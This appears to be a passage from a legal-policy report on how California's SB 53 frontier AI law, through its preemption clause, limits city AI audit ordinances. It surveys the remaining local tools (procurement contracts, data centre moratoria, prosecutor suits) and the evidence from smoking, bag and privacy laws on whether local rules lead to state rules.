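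The state's case is strongest at the third step. The disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent, such as the release of an engineered virus, would not be confined to one city. The act has also had influence well beyond San Francisco, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Other states' interest does not prove a statewide concern, but it makes frontier safety hard to describe as San Francisco's concern alone.

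San Francisco's best chance is at the fourth step. The state's concern is catastrophic harm, and it is not obvious how cancelling a city's safety audit would help prevent it. The state would answer that it is also concerned with keeping regulation workable, which dozens of differing local audits could disrupt. It would add that the clause is narrow, covering one subject and a small group of companies and leaving the city's other powers alone. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1991, resolved doubts about statewide concern in the state's favour, and refused to consider whether the Legislature's policy was wise. San Francisco would probably lose here too, though the question is closer than at the third step.

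### What a declaration of statewide concern is worth

Legislators often declare a subject a matter of statewide concern to help the state in such cases, as they did in the Consumer Privacy Act. SB 53 contains no such declaration. In the full text in AGORA, the opening findings don't mention statewide concern, municipal affairs or charter cities, and neither does a finding at the end that justifies keeping safety reports out of public records.

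The omission does little harm to the state's case at the third step. Before Vista's case, the Legislature had declared prevailing wages a statewide concern in uncodified sections of two statutes and again in a 2003 resolution. The California Supreme Court gave these declarations "great weight" but still ruled against the state. Kennard explained that judges should be especially slow to accept the Legislature's view when the dispute concerns its own power over cities. Justice Kathryn Werdegar, dissenting, thought the majority had given the declarations too little weight. Since the declarations did not decide whether fire station wages were a statewide concern, a court is unlikely to treat engineered pathogens as a municipal affair merely because the Legislature made no declaration about them.

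A more specific finding in SB 53 would have helped the state at the fourth step. In the 1979 tax law, the Legislature found that "divergent and competing" local taxes were impairing the uniform regulation of banks. The California Supreme Court relied on that finding, along with expert testimony and the history of bank taxation. SB 53 has no such finding, so the state's lawyers would have to supply the reason for section 5(f) themselves. Even if San Francisco won on this ground, its victory might not last, because under the 1991 decision the Legislature can later override a charter city by showing a statewide need that it failed to show the first time.

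### The conflict test without section 5(f)

If SB 53 had no section 5(f), San Francisco would not need its charter unless the audit ordinance conflicted with the rest of the act. The usual test comes from the California Supreme Court's *Sherwin-Williams Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (1993), and the California Supreme Court repeated it in a later case against Stockton. A local law conflicts with state law if it does any of the following:

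- duplicates the state law by covering the same ground
- contradicts it, for example by forbidding what the state requires
- enters a field that the state fully occupies, either in express words or by implication

A court may infer that the state occupies a field in three situations. State law may cover the subject so completely that it has become exclusively a state matter. State law may cover only part of the subject, but in terms that clearly rule out local additions. Or it may cover part of the subject when a local rule would burden people passing through more than it would help the city, as with traffic laws.

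The 1993 case shows how much room state law can leave for local rules. State law banned the sale of spray paint to minors and required shops to post a warning about vandalism. Los Angeles also ordered shops to keep spray cans and broad-tipped markers out of customers' reach. Two paint companies challenged the rule for spray cans, and the city won. Both laws targeted graffiti, but the state had not regulated how shops displayed their goods.

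An audit ordinance would probably pass the first two parts of the test. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to hire an assessor, so the ordinance would not duplicate it. A developer could still claim a contradiction, because the ordinance would remove a choice the state left to the company. That argument resembles the one that defeated Monterey County's limits on oil drilling, but there state law gave the decisions to a public official. SB 53 gives no official the power to decide whether a developer needs an audit. The dispute would therefore depend on whether the state had occupied the field by implication.

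### Oakland's lending ordinance

The most important precedent on that question is the California Supreme Court's *Amer. Financial v. City of Oakland* (2005). In October 2001 Oakland adopted an ordinance against predatory lending, which included excessive fees and loans that borrowers could not repay. Eight days later, Governor Gray Davis signed a state law on the same subject. The state law had no clause on local rules, and Oakland's ordinance was stricter in most respects:

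| | State law | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loan covered | $250,000 | $359,650 by 2005 |
| Fees that brought a loan under the strictest rules | Over 6% of the loan | At least 5%, or $800 if greater |
| Credit counselling | Lender must encourage it in writing | Borrower must speak to a counsellor or waive counselling in writing |
| Investors who bought the loan | Largely protected from claims | Open to the same claims as the lender |
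| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation |

A lenders' trade group, the American Financial Services Association, sued five days after the signing. The trial court upheld nearly all of the ordinance and the Court of Appeal upheld all of it, but the Supreme Court struck it down 4–3.

Justice Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, found that the state had occupied the field by implication. The state law specified in detail which loans it covered, what lenders could not do, who was liable and what defences they had. The city could not name another California municipality that had tried to regulate mortgage lending in over 150 years. Lenders also sold their loans to investors nationwide, and Brown thought hundreds of differing local rules would make effective regulation impossible.

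Brown put particular weight on the balance that legislators had struck between stopping abuses and avoiding rules so strict that, they worried, lenders would turn away from people with poor credit. In her view, Oakland had passed a "line item veto" of the decisions it disliked by making investors liable when the state had chosen not to. The ordinance was invalid even for loans too large for the state law to cover, because Brown treated the Legislature's decision to leave those loans alone as part of the same balance.

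Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, argued that the Legislature had deliberately not addressed local rules. Seven industry representatives had asked a Senate committee for a clause barring such rules. Carole Migden, one of the bill's authors, told the committee that "we've decided" to be silent on the point so that both industry and consumers could accept the bill. The trade group's own brief admitted that taking a position either way would have risked the bill's defeat. The court's earlier cases required a clear indication that the Legislature intended to exclude cities, and George did not see how a deadlock could provide one.

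He also thought that Oakland had special reasons to act. The city council had found that many residents in its poorer districts were "house rich" and "cash poor", which made them targets. A federal study of 1998 loans had found that subprime lending was five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones. Foreclosures could also leave whole streets derelict. In his view, the state law set minimum protections and Oakland had added to them. If the local rules drove lenders away, the Legislature could later expressly bar such rules.

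According to American Banker's *In Brief*, the Oakland decision also brought down a similar Los Angeles measure, and a lawyer in the field expected the ruling to cut off a "cascade of new municipal ordinances" in California.

### How far the Oakland reasoning would apply to AI

Much of Brown's reasoning would help a frontier developer. Companies usually release a model everywhere at once, so an audit that delays a release in San Francisco could delay it worldwide. The act's findings also describe a balance between AI's benefits and risks. The local interest that George stressed is weaker here. Oakland could show that lenders were targeting its residents, but people in San Francisco are no more exposed to an AI-assisted pandemic than people in Fresno.

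Other parts favour the city. SB 53 regulates much less than the lending law, mostly requiring developers to publish and follow plans they write themselves. California had no long history of regulating frontier AI before 2026. The act also makes its duties cumulative with those under other law, which would give San Francisco an argument that Oakland lacked. Brown had noted that nothing in the lending law preserved local ordinances, although SB 53's clause does not mention ordinances either.

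The removal of the audit requirement from SB 53 would probably not help developers much, because the majority in the Oakland case held that a provision's removal from a bill is little help in determining what the Legislature intended. Developers could still point out that a city restoring the audits would undo part of a compromise, since *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. But they would do better to rely on the balance in the enacted text.

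### What section 5(f) adds

The clause matters most for modest local rules. These estimates compare the likely results for several hypothetical measures, each adopted in 2027 unless the table gives another date.

| Local measure | Without section 5(f) | With section 5(f) |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of SB 53's duties, enforced by the city attorney | Void as a duplicate | Void |
| A full safety code for frontier developers, with audits, capability limits and heavy penalties | Probably void | Void |
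| A single outside audit before release | About even | Void |
| A duty to notify the city's emergency department of critical safety incidents | Probably valid | Void |
| An audit rule for frontier developers adopted in 2024 | About even | Probably valid |
| An audit rule for developers below the state's threshold | About even | Probably valid |

The full safety code would most closely resemble Oakland's ordinance, so section 5(f) would only make its preemption certain. The duty to notify is more like the Los Angeles rule on displaying spray paint, a small addition on a point the state had left open. Without section 5(f), the duty would probably survive.

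In the last two rows, the clause helps cities. Implied preemption can defeat an ordinance older than the state law, as it did in Oakland, and it can cover cases the state chose not to regulate. Section 5(f) has a start date and a defined subject, which suggests that legislators meant to leave other local rules alone. The California Supreme Court wrote in the Oakland case that courts infer that a statute occupies a field only when the statute doesn't state the Legislature's intention. A city could quote this against any attempt to extend SB 53's bar by implication. The sentence isn't conclusive, because the court was explaining why the Legislature's silence did not save Oakland's ordinance and had no narrow express clause before it.

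The certainty section 5(f) provides has practical value because lawsuits over local ordinances can take years. The parties in the Oakland case agreed to suspend the city's ordinance in October 2001, and it stayed on hold until the city lost in January 2005. Without section 5(f), a council considering an AI ordinance might have accepted a lawsuit that long for an even chance of winning, but few city attorneys would recommend that now.

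The California Supreme Court's 1993 decision in the spray paint case also points to a possible weakness in the clause. In 1981 the Legislature declared in an uncodified section that the state's spray paint law preempted local rules on the sale and possession of larger cans. In 1988 it rewrote the law to cover cans of every size but did not repeat the declaration. The court held that the declaration applied only to the 1981 act. Section 5(f) is also uncodified, and it begins "This act preempts". If legislators change SB 53's definitions after the Department of Technology makes its recommendations, a city could argue that the bar does not apply to the amended law. The argument is weaker than it was in the 1993 case, where a separate statute protected local spray paint rules unless the Legislature overrode it. Legislators could avoid the problem by repeating the clause in any amendment.

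### The limit at the city's border

Section 7's phrase "within its limits" would restrict the audit ordinance even if SB 53 had never passed. Disputes over this limit can arise between neighbouring governments. In *Great Western Shows, Inc. v. County of Los Angeles* (2002), a federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether the county could regulate gun sales on land it owned inside an incorporated city. The California Supreme Court said it could, but the county needed a ruling even for its own property.

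San Francisco has power over a developer's offices and what its staff do there, but the company may train its models in data centres in other states and serve them to customers from there. The city could say that it is regulating the decision to release a model, which managers make at headquarters. The developer would reply that the city is really trying to control a product in places where it has no authority. When the court upheld a Los Angeles business tax in 1903, it stressed that the tax affected only the city's residents and taxpayers and people doing business there. A San Francisco rule that kept a model off the market in Texas would also affect people with no such ties to the city.

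The ordinance would be easier to defend in court if it covered only work done in the city, such as safety tests that staff run there or the security of model weights stored there. But a developer could then avoid it more easily, by moving the work to another city.

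## What cities and counties can still do

San Francisco's supervisors cannot pass the audit ordinance, but the city still buys software, owns land, issues building permits and employs lawyers who can sue under state law. Other cities and counties have most of these powers too. Section 5(f) does not remove them, although a court would look closely at a city that used one to impose a barred rule.

### Buyers and owners compared with regulators

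A government regulates when it imposes a duty on companies whether or not they do business with it. When it buys a product or rents out a building, it can set terms as a private customer or landlord would, and a company that dislikes them can decline the deal. Courts often give governments more freedom in these roles, because a statute that limits local regulation rarely obliges a city to buy anything.

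The US Supreme Court distinguished between regulating companies and making purchasing decisions in two labour cases. In 1986 it struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing past conduct rather than protecting the quality of its purchases. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency insist on a labour agreement for the clean-up of Boston Harbor, because the agency wanted that one project finished without strikes. Both cases concerned conflicts with federal law, but a California court would probably find the reasoning useful.

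California's closest case is *Great Western Shows*, which concerned gun sales at the Los Angeles County fairgrounds. The county owned the site but had leased it to a private association for 56 years. In 1999 it banned gun and ammunition sales on all county property, openly aiming to discourage one company's show. The company argued that the county had given up its role as owner by signing the lease and was therefore acting as a regulator.

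The California Supreme Court disagreed. A state statute let counties "manage" their property, which included deciding, by ordinance or contract, how people used it. The court gave no special weight to the distinction between owner and regulator, though it accepted that the distinction might matter for airports. The county lost income because it lowered the association's rent to reflect the lost gun shows.

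The decision helps cities because the court upheld the county's ban even though it was stricter than state law and had an obvious target. It does not fully settle the question of AI purchasing, because the county was acting as a property owner rather than a buyer, and the court relied on a statute about county property. The gun show laws also referred to "applicable local laws", while SB 53 has an express bar on local rules. The court left open whether the county could have banned gun shows on private land.

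The case applies most directly to a city that rents a building to a frontier developer. The city could require an outside audit in the lease. An ordinance requiring audits of every frontier developer on city land would be riskier, because section 5(f) specifically lists ordinances among the local rules it voids.

Charter cities can also cite the Vista decision, which protected a city's choices about spending its own money. As a charter city, San Francisco might well be able to keep a rule about its own purchases.

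### A contract that requires an outside audit

Suppose San José wants an AI assistant for its staff, built on a frontier model. Its contract could include these terms:

- Before delivery, the vendor supplies a safety report from an auditor independent of both the vendor and the model's developer.
- The auditor tests the version that the city will use, including whether it gives expert help with biological weapons and how easily users can defeat its safeguards.
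- The vendor supplies a new report whenever the developer substantially modifies the model.
- If a report is late or reveals a serious weakness that the developer has not fixed, the city may stop using the product and recover its fees.

A city contract that requires an audit from the vendor should fall outside section 5(f), because the city has not adopted a law. The vendor owes the audit only because it signed the contract.

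A council ordinance putting the same terms in every city AI contract, however, would be a local law, so the city would have to argue that it regulates the city's own buying, not frontier developers. That argument is good if the ordinance covers all high-risk AI products the city buys, and weaker if it names frontier developers. The argument would probably fail if the city refused to deal with any developer that had not audited all its models, including those the city would never use, because a court could then compare the ordinance to Wisconsin's boycott.

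Public buyers already have templates for contract terms they can demand. The European Union's model clauses for high-risk AI include an assessment before delivery and detailed audit provisions, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Open Contracting Partnership, a group that works on public purchasing, warns in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

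A city that requires an outside audit of the AI model behind a product could easily be asking for something vendors cannot provide. Many vendors are small software companies that build on someone else's model and have no right to send an auditor into OpenAI or Anthropic. The city could accept an audit that the developer has already commissioned. Before inviting bids, it could also check the developer's transparency report to see what role outside evaluators played.

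### The purchasing rules cities use

The best-documented local purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026 are templates from the GovAI Coalition rather than ordinances. San José founded the coalition in November 2023 with around 50 public agencies. In April 2026 the city council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*).

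The coalition publishes standard contract clauses for AI systems and an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered both critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's data, testing and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet and that, in practice, vendors must complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

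The same researchers interviewed 19 vendors and public officials and examined 39 completed FactSheets. Officials wanted to use the answers to check for risks, while vendors often treated the form as marketing or a minor obligation. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checked whether a form was complete, not whether it was accurate. These findings may not apply to frontier developers, since the vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees and the largest AI companies already publish long technical documents. But they suggest that a city should not treat a vendor's own answers as a substitute for an audit.

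A shared audit clause would give cities more bargaining power than San José has alone. The coalition has over 600 member organisations, which already reuse each other's documents. The City of San José's *Multi-package Procurement*, a notice about buying data and automation tools, lists creating purchasing documents for other public bodies as one of its aims.

Some local AI rules apply only to local government. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 288-24* (2024) created a public inventory of the AI that the city uses. It predates the cut-off in section 5(f), but a similar ordinance passed today would also be permitted, because it would require disclosures from city departments without regulating developers.

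### Data centre permits and moratoria

Cities have been much more active on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that California communities passed or proposed between June and late October 2026.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals. Under Government Code section 65858, a council can impose one for 45 days, then extend it by ten months and 15 days, and then by up to a year (Contra Costa News, *Oakley Agrees to Urgency Ordinance for Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). The council needs a four-fifths vote and must find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. A developer could challenge a moratorium that lacked evidence of such a threat or outlasted the two-year limit.

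Two California cities had banned data centres permanently by the end of August 2026, according to KVCR's *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026). Monterey Park's voters approved a ban in June, and the council of Coachella, a desert city east of Los Angeles, passed one in August. Coachella had begun with a moratorium. City of Coachella's *Urgency Ordinance No. 1229*, adopted on 4 June 2026, halted approvals for 45 days on these grounds:

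- heavy demand on an electrical grid that the city had not shown could cope
- use of water for cooling in a region prone to drought
- noise, and pollution from diesel backup generators
- fire risks from lithium-ion batteries and stored fuel

The council later extended the pause. Its permanent ban covers large data centres used for AI but exempts some small facilities. KVCR reported that the council also ended a utility agreement with Stronghold Power Systems, which had planned a large campus. Stronghold estimated that the campus's first phase could have brought in $54 million a year in public revenue.

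Other cities have turned to temporary pauses on data centres. San Diego's council unanimously backed a 45-day halt in October after a developer floated a site near Old Town. San José has at least 40 data centres, according to CalMatters. *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (Menconi, 2026) reported that the city paused approvals on 17 November while it completed new standards. Those standards would require carbon-neutral electricity, sewer monitoring and regular reports on water and power use, according to KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect* (2026).

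Section 5(f) does not bar data center moratoriums. Coachella's moratorium named AI training, but it also covered cloud storage and email servers, and none of its findings concerned what a model could do or how its developer tested it. Some opponents of data centers have wider motives. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* links the resistance partly to fears about jobs and the power of technology companies. A developer could quote opponents' remarks about these fears in court, but neither fear is about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

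The measures also don't make models safer. A developer that cannot build in Coachella can train the same model in Texas, run the same tests, and sell it to people in Coachella. Local bans might slow AI development if they made computing power scarce everywhere, but California's cities control too little of the supply. Begert's *The other anti-data center movement* contrasts California with Virginia, Texas and Ohio, where residents are fighting sites of more than 400 megawatts.

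A city might try to grant building permits only to data centres whose tenants have had their frontier models audited. SB 53 would bar that condition even if the city called it a land-use rule. Monterey County also presented its limits on oil drilling as land-use rules, and state law still preempted them.

### Suits by local prosecutors

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but local prosecutors can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Violating almost any other law counts as unlawful under this statute, so a prosecutor can base a case on a law that gives local officials no role in enforcement.

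Any district attorney can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. So can the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people, and the county counsel of counties containing a city that large. Other local lawyers can sue in narrower circumstances, often with the district attorney's consent. A court can order a company to stop violating the law and to pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek penalties for violations outside his county.

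Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test. San Francisco's city attorney could sue, arguing that this breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. Section 5(f) would not block the suit, because the city would be enforcing state law rather than adopting its own. The dispute would be over whether the sentence in SB 53 that limits enforcement to the Attorney General does.

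The city attorney has a good textual argument. The sentence covers only a "civil penalty described in this section" (text in AGORA), and the Unfair Competition Law has its own penalties and injunctions. Under Section 5(c), the act's duties also do not limit "rights or remedies under existing law".

Two precedents also help. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court allowed a private group to sue shops under the Unfair Competition Law for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute gave the group no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it let customers base such a claim on a federal banking law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. The court has held that another statute blocks an Unfair Competition Law suit only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

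The developer would reply that "only by the Attorney General" is such a bar. It would argue that legislators chose one enforcer and a penalty that depends on severity, and that letting dozens of local prosecutors seek penalties on a different scale would undermine that choice. The developer could also point to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which expressly preserves penalties under "all other laws of this state". The chapter on frameworks has no similar sentence, which might mean that legislators wanted its penalties to be exclusive.

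A court could reasonably accept either side's argument. The city attorney has a stronger case for an injunction than for money, because the sentence about the Attorney General does not mention injunctions. An injunction would also matter more, because it would require the company to complete the missing test. A fine of $2,500 is trivial to a company with revenue above $500 million, unless the court counts each customer as a separate violation.

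The same theory might reach a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report. Such a developer violates SB 53 but does not face its penalty, and it would argue that legislators exempted it deliberately. If a company misleads customers about safety, the city attorney may not need SB 53, since deceiving the public is already a "fraudulent" practice.

Such a suit would ordinarily enforce the standard the developer wrote for itself, however modest. A settlement could go further. The developer might agree to yearly outside audits, and a judge could make that promise binding. Section 5(f) should not affect the agreement, because a court judgment between two parties is not a local law.

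### Warnings to local agencies

A local agency may also be the first to hear of an emergency. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent danger, and they can report it to a city police or fire department. The developer decides which agency to tell, subject to the nature of the incident and any other legal requirements. A city can't pass an ordinance requiring a copy of every report, but it can publish a contact for these reports, ask local developers to use it and train staff to respond.

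A developer worried about secrecy may prefer to notify a state or federal agency rather than a city. SB 53 exempts incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services from the public records law, but the exemption does not mention notices to local police. Other exemptions might protect those notices. City staff who spot a critical safety incident can report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports from the public but need not review them.

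### Which powers can create a stronger requirement

Of these tools, only a contract or lease lets a city require an outside audit before anyone has broken the law. The requirement would apply only to companies that want the city's business, but developers often sell the same model to many customers, so an audit for San José could cover a model that millions of other people use.

Local prosecutors can enforce a developer's existing duties, but can add new ones only if the developer agrees to them in a settlement. Cities and counties can also use data centre rules to control where companies build, while their resolutions and emergency planning depend on developers' cooperation. These tools give local governments some influence over frontier developers, but no power to require a safety test.

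## Whether local rules have led to stronger state rules

A city ordinance on AI safety would bind only a few companies, but state legislators might copy it. If they often copy local rules, section 5(f) removes a source of future state law as well as the ordinances themselves. If they rarely do, or if local rules make them less inclined to act, supporters of stronger requirements lose much less from the bar. Researchers have studied the question mainly through smoking laws, and California has its own examples involving bank privacy, plastic bags, rent-setting software and soda.

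### Antismoking laws in cities and states

The main study is *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), by the political scientists Shipan and Volden. It describes two opposite effects that local laws could have on a state legislature. In a snowball effect, each local law makes a state law more likely, because it shows that the policy is popular and workable, and because businesses that fear losing customers to the next town want the same rule everywhere. In a pressure valve effect, local laws make a state law less likely, because the people who most want a law get one at home and stop lobbying the state.

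They tested this on three kinds of law that states adopted between 1975 and 2000. Forty states limited smoking in government buildings, 32 limited it in restaurants, and 31 banned selling cigarettes singly or outside their original packs. Such sales make cigarettes easier for teenagers to buy. The local data covered the 663 cities with more than 50,000 people, about half of which had adopted some control on smoking. For each state and year, the researchers calculated the share of the population living in cities that already had a similar law.

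They then estimated the chance that a state without a given law would adopt it in a given year, using 2,256 combinations of state, year and type of law. The estimates accounted for neighbouring states' laws, federal pressure, tobacco growing, the number of smokers, lobbying, political ideology, party control and health spending.

On average, local laws had no detectable effect. Shipan and Volden suspected that the snowball and the pressure valve were cancelling each other out, so they let the effect vary with how professional the legislature was. Professional legislatures pay their members more, have larger staffs and sit for longer, which gives them more capacity to learn from cities. On an index of professionalism, the estimated effect of local coverage on the log odds of state adoption (a measure that rises with the probability) was:

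effect = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

Local laws made state action less likely in states that scored below 0.32 and more likely in states that scored above it. The negative effect was statistically significant at the 90% confidence level only for scores below 0.20, which just over half the states had, and the positive effect only for scores above 0.52. About a third of states scored between 0.20 and 0.52.

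The pattern is easier to see when legislators' pay replaces the index. These are the estimated chances that a state would adopt restaurant restrictions in a given year:

| Legislators' annual pay, in 2000 dollars | No residents covered by local laws | Half of residents covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

California's legislative salaries put it among the states where Shipan and Volden's results point to a snowball effect, in which local rules make a state rule more likely. They noted that $50,000 was only about half of what California's legislators earned. But they did not estimate an effect for California separately, and states paying more than $55,000 made up only about a tenth of the sample, so the results for high salaries depend on a few states.

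Their second finding, about lobbying, is weaker. When they combined the three kinds of law, each additional 1% of residents covered by local laws lowered the odds of state adoption by over 3% in states where no health organization was among the 20 most influential lobbies, and raised them by just over 2% where one was in the top 10. When they examined the laws separately, the difference was statistically significant only for laws on sales outside the original pack. They also measured the lobbies' influence only in 1994 and gave no figure for California.

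The study cannot rule out that a change in public opinion produced both the local and the state laws. It also counted any smoking restriction as an adoption, so a state law with many exemptions counted as much as a complete ban. It therefore shows when local laws led states to act, but not whether the state laws were as strict as the local ones.

### Evidence from other subjects

Little other research addresses the question. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science* reviewed 39 articles on how health policies spread and found that only three examined how policies move from lower to higher levels of government.

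Interviews in ten states for *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, a study of laws raising the tobacco purchase age to 21, support the snowball effect. More than 230 localities in Massachusetts passed such a law before the state did, which showed legislators that the policy was popular. In Utah, people involved in the campaign said local activity had prompted the state to consider a uniform rule. Participants can overrate how much their side's early victories mattered, but the Utah account matches the demand for uniformity in some of California's cases.

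Paid sick leave is a counterexample. *The adoption of paid sick leave in US states* used a dataset of every state and municipal policy to test whether local laws had led states to pass their own, and did not find strong support for the idea. Female representation in state government was a better predictor of state adoption. Local rules can therefore spread without making a state law much more likely, even when employers have an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules.

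### What happens under a state bar

Shipan and Volden left preemption for later work. Other researchers have since compared places with and without state bars on local smoking laws. Their results are less clear than health campaigners' common view that such bars are harmful.

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) counted the local smoking laws in force in 2001. States with a bar on local restrictions had an average of 34.8 and the others had 80.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also depend on how California is classified. It had 706 local laws, more than the total for the 18 states with a bar, so the paper must have put it in the other group. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) treats California as a state that barred local workplace smoking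 laws throughout 1999–2021. If California were moved to the group with a bar, that group would have the higher average, about 70 compared with 61.

Chakraborty and colleagues' own evidence is better because they followed the same states over time. They found that significantly fewer localities passed workplace smoking laws while a bar was in force. In Illinois, two localities passed such laws during the state's bar and 27 after its repeal. In Louisiana, none did during the bar and 21 did after its repeal. The political change that made repeal possible may explain some of the increase, but a bar does seem to suppress local lawmaking.

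Preemption does not stop local lawmaking completely. Nine California localities passed workplace smoking laws during those years, and 17 passed laws for restaurants or bars. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe an earlier study of California's Smoke-free Workplace Act of 1994, which had 16 loopholes. By 2018 local governments had closed an average of six, for example by banning smoking at outdoor restaurant tables, music festivals and taxi stands. Larger and richer communities were the most active. Section 5(f) leaves similar gaps for local rules, such as rules for developers below the computing threshold, but a city cannot use them to test the central idea of auditing a frontier developer.

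A bar might also affect public opinion. Mowery and colleagues found that smokers in states that barred local smoke-free rules were less likely to support such rules than smokers elsewhere, after adjusting for other differences. They suggested that local debates and living under a local law change people's minds. Legislators may also have been more willing to pass a bar where smokers already opposed restrictions.

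*State Preemptions and Affordable Housing Policy* (2022) found that more professional legislatures were less likely to bar local housing rules. California's Legislature is professional enough to put the state in the snowball group, but it has still barred local rules on several subjects, including three of the four below.

### Four subjects on which California cities acted first

| Subject | Local rules before the state acted | State action | What happened to local rules |
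|---|---|---|---|
| Financial privacy | At least 6, from 2002 | Privacy act, 2003 | The act voided them |
| Plastic bags | Between 120 and 151, over about 15 years | Ban on single-use bags, 2014 | Old rules stayed, but cities could not add new ones |
| Rent-setting software | At least 4, from 2024 | Restrictions passed in 2025 | The wider state law overtook San Diego's |
| Soda taxes | 4, from 2014 | Bar on new local taxes, 2018, but no state tax | Old taxes stayed, but the state barred new ones until 2031 |

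#### Financial privacy

In January 2000, two California legislators introduced the first of several bills to require banks to ask customers' permission before sharing their information, according to a timeline by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The bills failed, as did another in 2002. That year Daly City, San Mateo County and Contra Costa County passed their own ordinances. San Francisco and the counties of Alameda and Santa Cruz followed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Parts of Laws Upheld That Limit Banks' Sharing of Personal Data*.

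Bank of America and Wells Fargo sued to block the first three ordinances. In July 2003, federal judge Claudia Wilken upheld the requirement that banks get customers' approval before sharing their information with unaffiliated companies. An insurance trade group warned that the ruling could lead to "hundreds of local ordinances in California alone", according to Insurance Journal's *Calif. Judge Gives Split Decision on Local Privacy Ordinances* (2003). The Legislature passed a statewide act soon afterwards.

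The timing suggests that the ordinances helped, but the Legislature faced stronger pressure from privacy campaigners, who had collected enough signatures to put a measure on the state ballot. The ACLU's *California Privacy Act a Key Victory in Ongoing Financial Privacy Battle* credits this threat, noting that 72% of voters in North Dakota had approved a similar measure a year earlier. State bills had contained the idea since 2000, so it did not come from the cities. The cities mainly contributed a partial court victory, which showed that federal law left room for stricter rules, and the prospect of many more ordinances.

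The state act then voided the ordinances. Consumer Watchdog had objected to this in *Gov. Davis/Speier Privacy Legislation Riddled With Loopholes*, saying the Bay Area laws allowed less sharing among affiliated companies than the bill did. Residents of the six places lost some protection, though Californians elsewhere gained it. The banks did not get the uniformity they wanted. Consumer Watchdog quoted a Bank of America spokesman who favoured a national standard over different rules in "different states or other jurisdictions".

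#### Plastic bags

The plastic bag bans are the clearest example of local rules leading to a statewide one. Legal Planet's *California Becomes First State to Ban Disposable Plastic Bags* (2014), an article on an environmental law blog, counted about 120 local laws, covering 10 million of the state's 38 million people. McGreevy's *Gov. Brown signs phase-out of single-use plastic bags in stores* (2014) gave 127, and *The Story of Bags*, by the campaign group Californians Against Waste, later gave 151.

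For years the California Grocers Association fought these ordinances one at a time. Around 2012 it concluded that its members would be better off with one state standard than with hundreds of local ones. Legal Planet described the association's change of position as critical to the state ban. Bag manufacturers continued to resist, often by suing cities under the state's environmental review law, but the California Supreme Court had rejected that approach in 2011.

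The local laws also gave legislators practical evidence, because shops serving millions of people already operated under them. Lake Tahoe News' *Calif. first state to ban plastic bags* (2014) reported that State Senator Alex Padilla, who wrote the state bill, credited its momentum to the cities and counties that had acted first. The state law banned single-use plastic bags and set a charge of at least 10 cents for paper ones.

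The bag law's preemption clause resembles section 5(f). It voided local bag ordinances adopted on or after 1 September 2014, 29 days before the governor signed the bill, and left older ones in force. A Legal Planet post favored a single set of state standards, but guessed that cities and counties would have opposed, and perhaps defeated, a bill that cancelled their existing laws. SB 53 faced no such resistance, and its cut-off came almost nine months before signing. Many cities had bag laws to defend, but no city is known to have had a rule on frontier developers, which may explain the difference.

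#### Rent-setting software

The most recent case is also the closest to AI, since the rules govern what software may do. Some landlords use programs that analyse competitors' private data and recommend rents. Critics say this lets landlords coordinate prices without speaking to each other. San Francisco's supervisors passed the country's first ban on 30 July 2024, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Smart Cities Dive. The ban covers both the sale and the use of such programs, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *New law prohibits algorithmic devices used to set rents in San Francisco*.

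State legislators considered algorithmic rent-setting in the same year but failed to pass a bill, KQED reported. Berkeley and San Diego then adopted bans, according to CRE Daily's *San Diego Cracks Down on Rent Algorithms with New Ban*, and Santa Monica had one by July 2025 (PYMNTS's *Santa Monica Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools Amid Housing Crisis* (2025)). The Legislature passed a law later that year. GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025) quoted a commentator who expected the state law to overtake San Diego's ordinance on 1 January 2026, because the ordinance let programs use public data and the state law did not.

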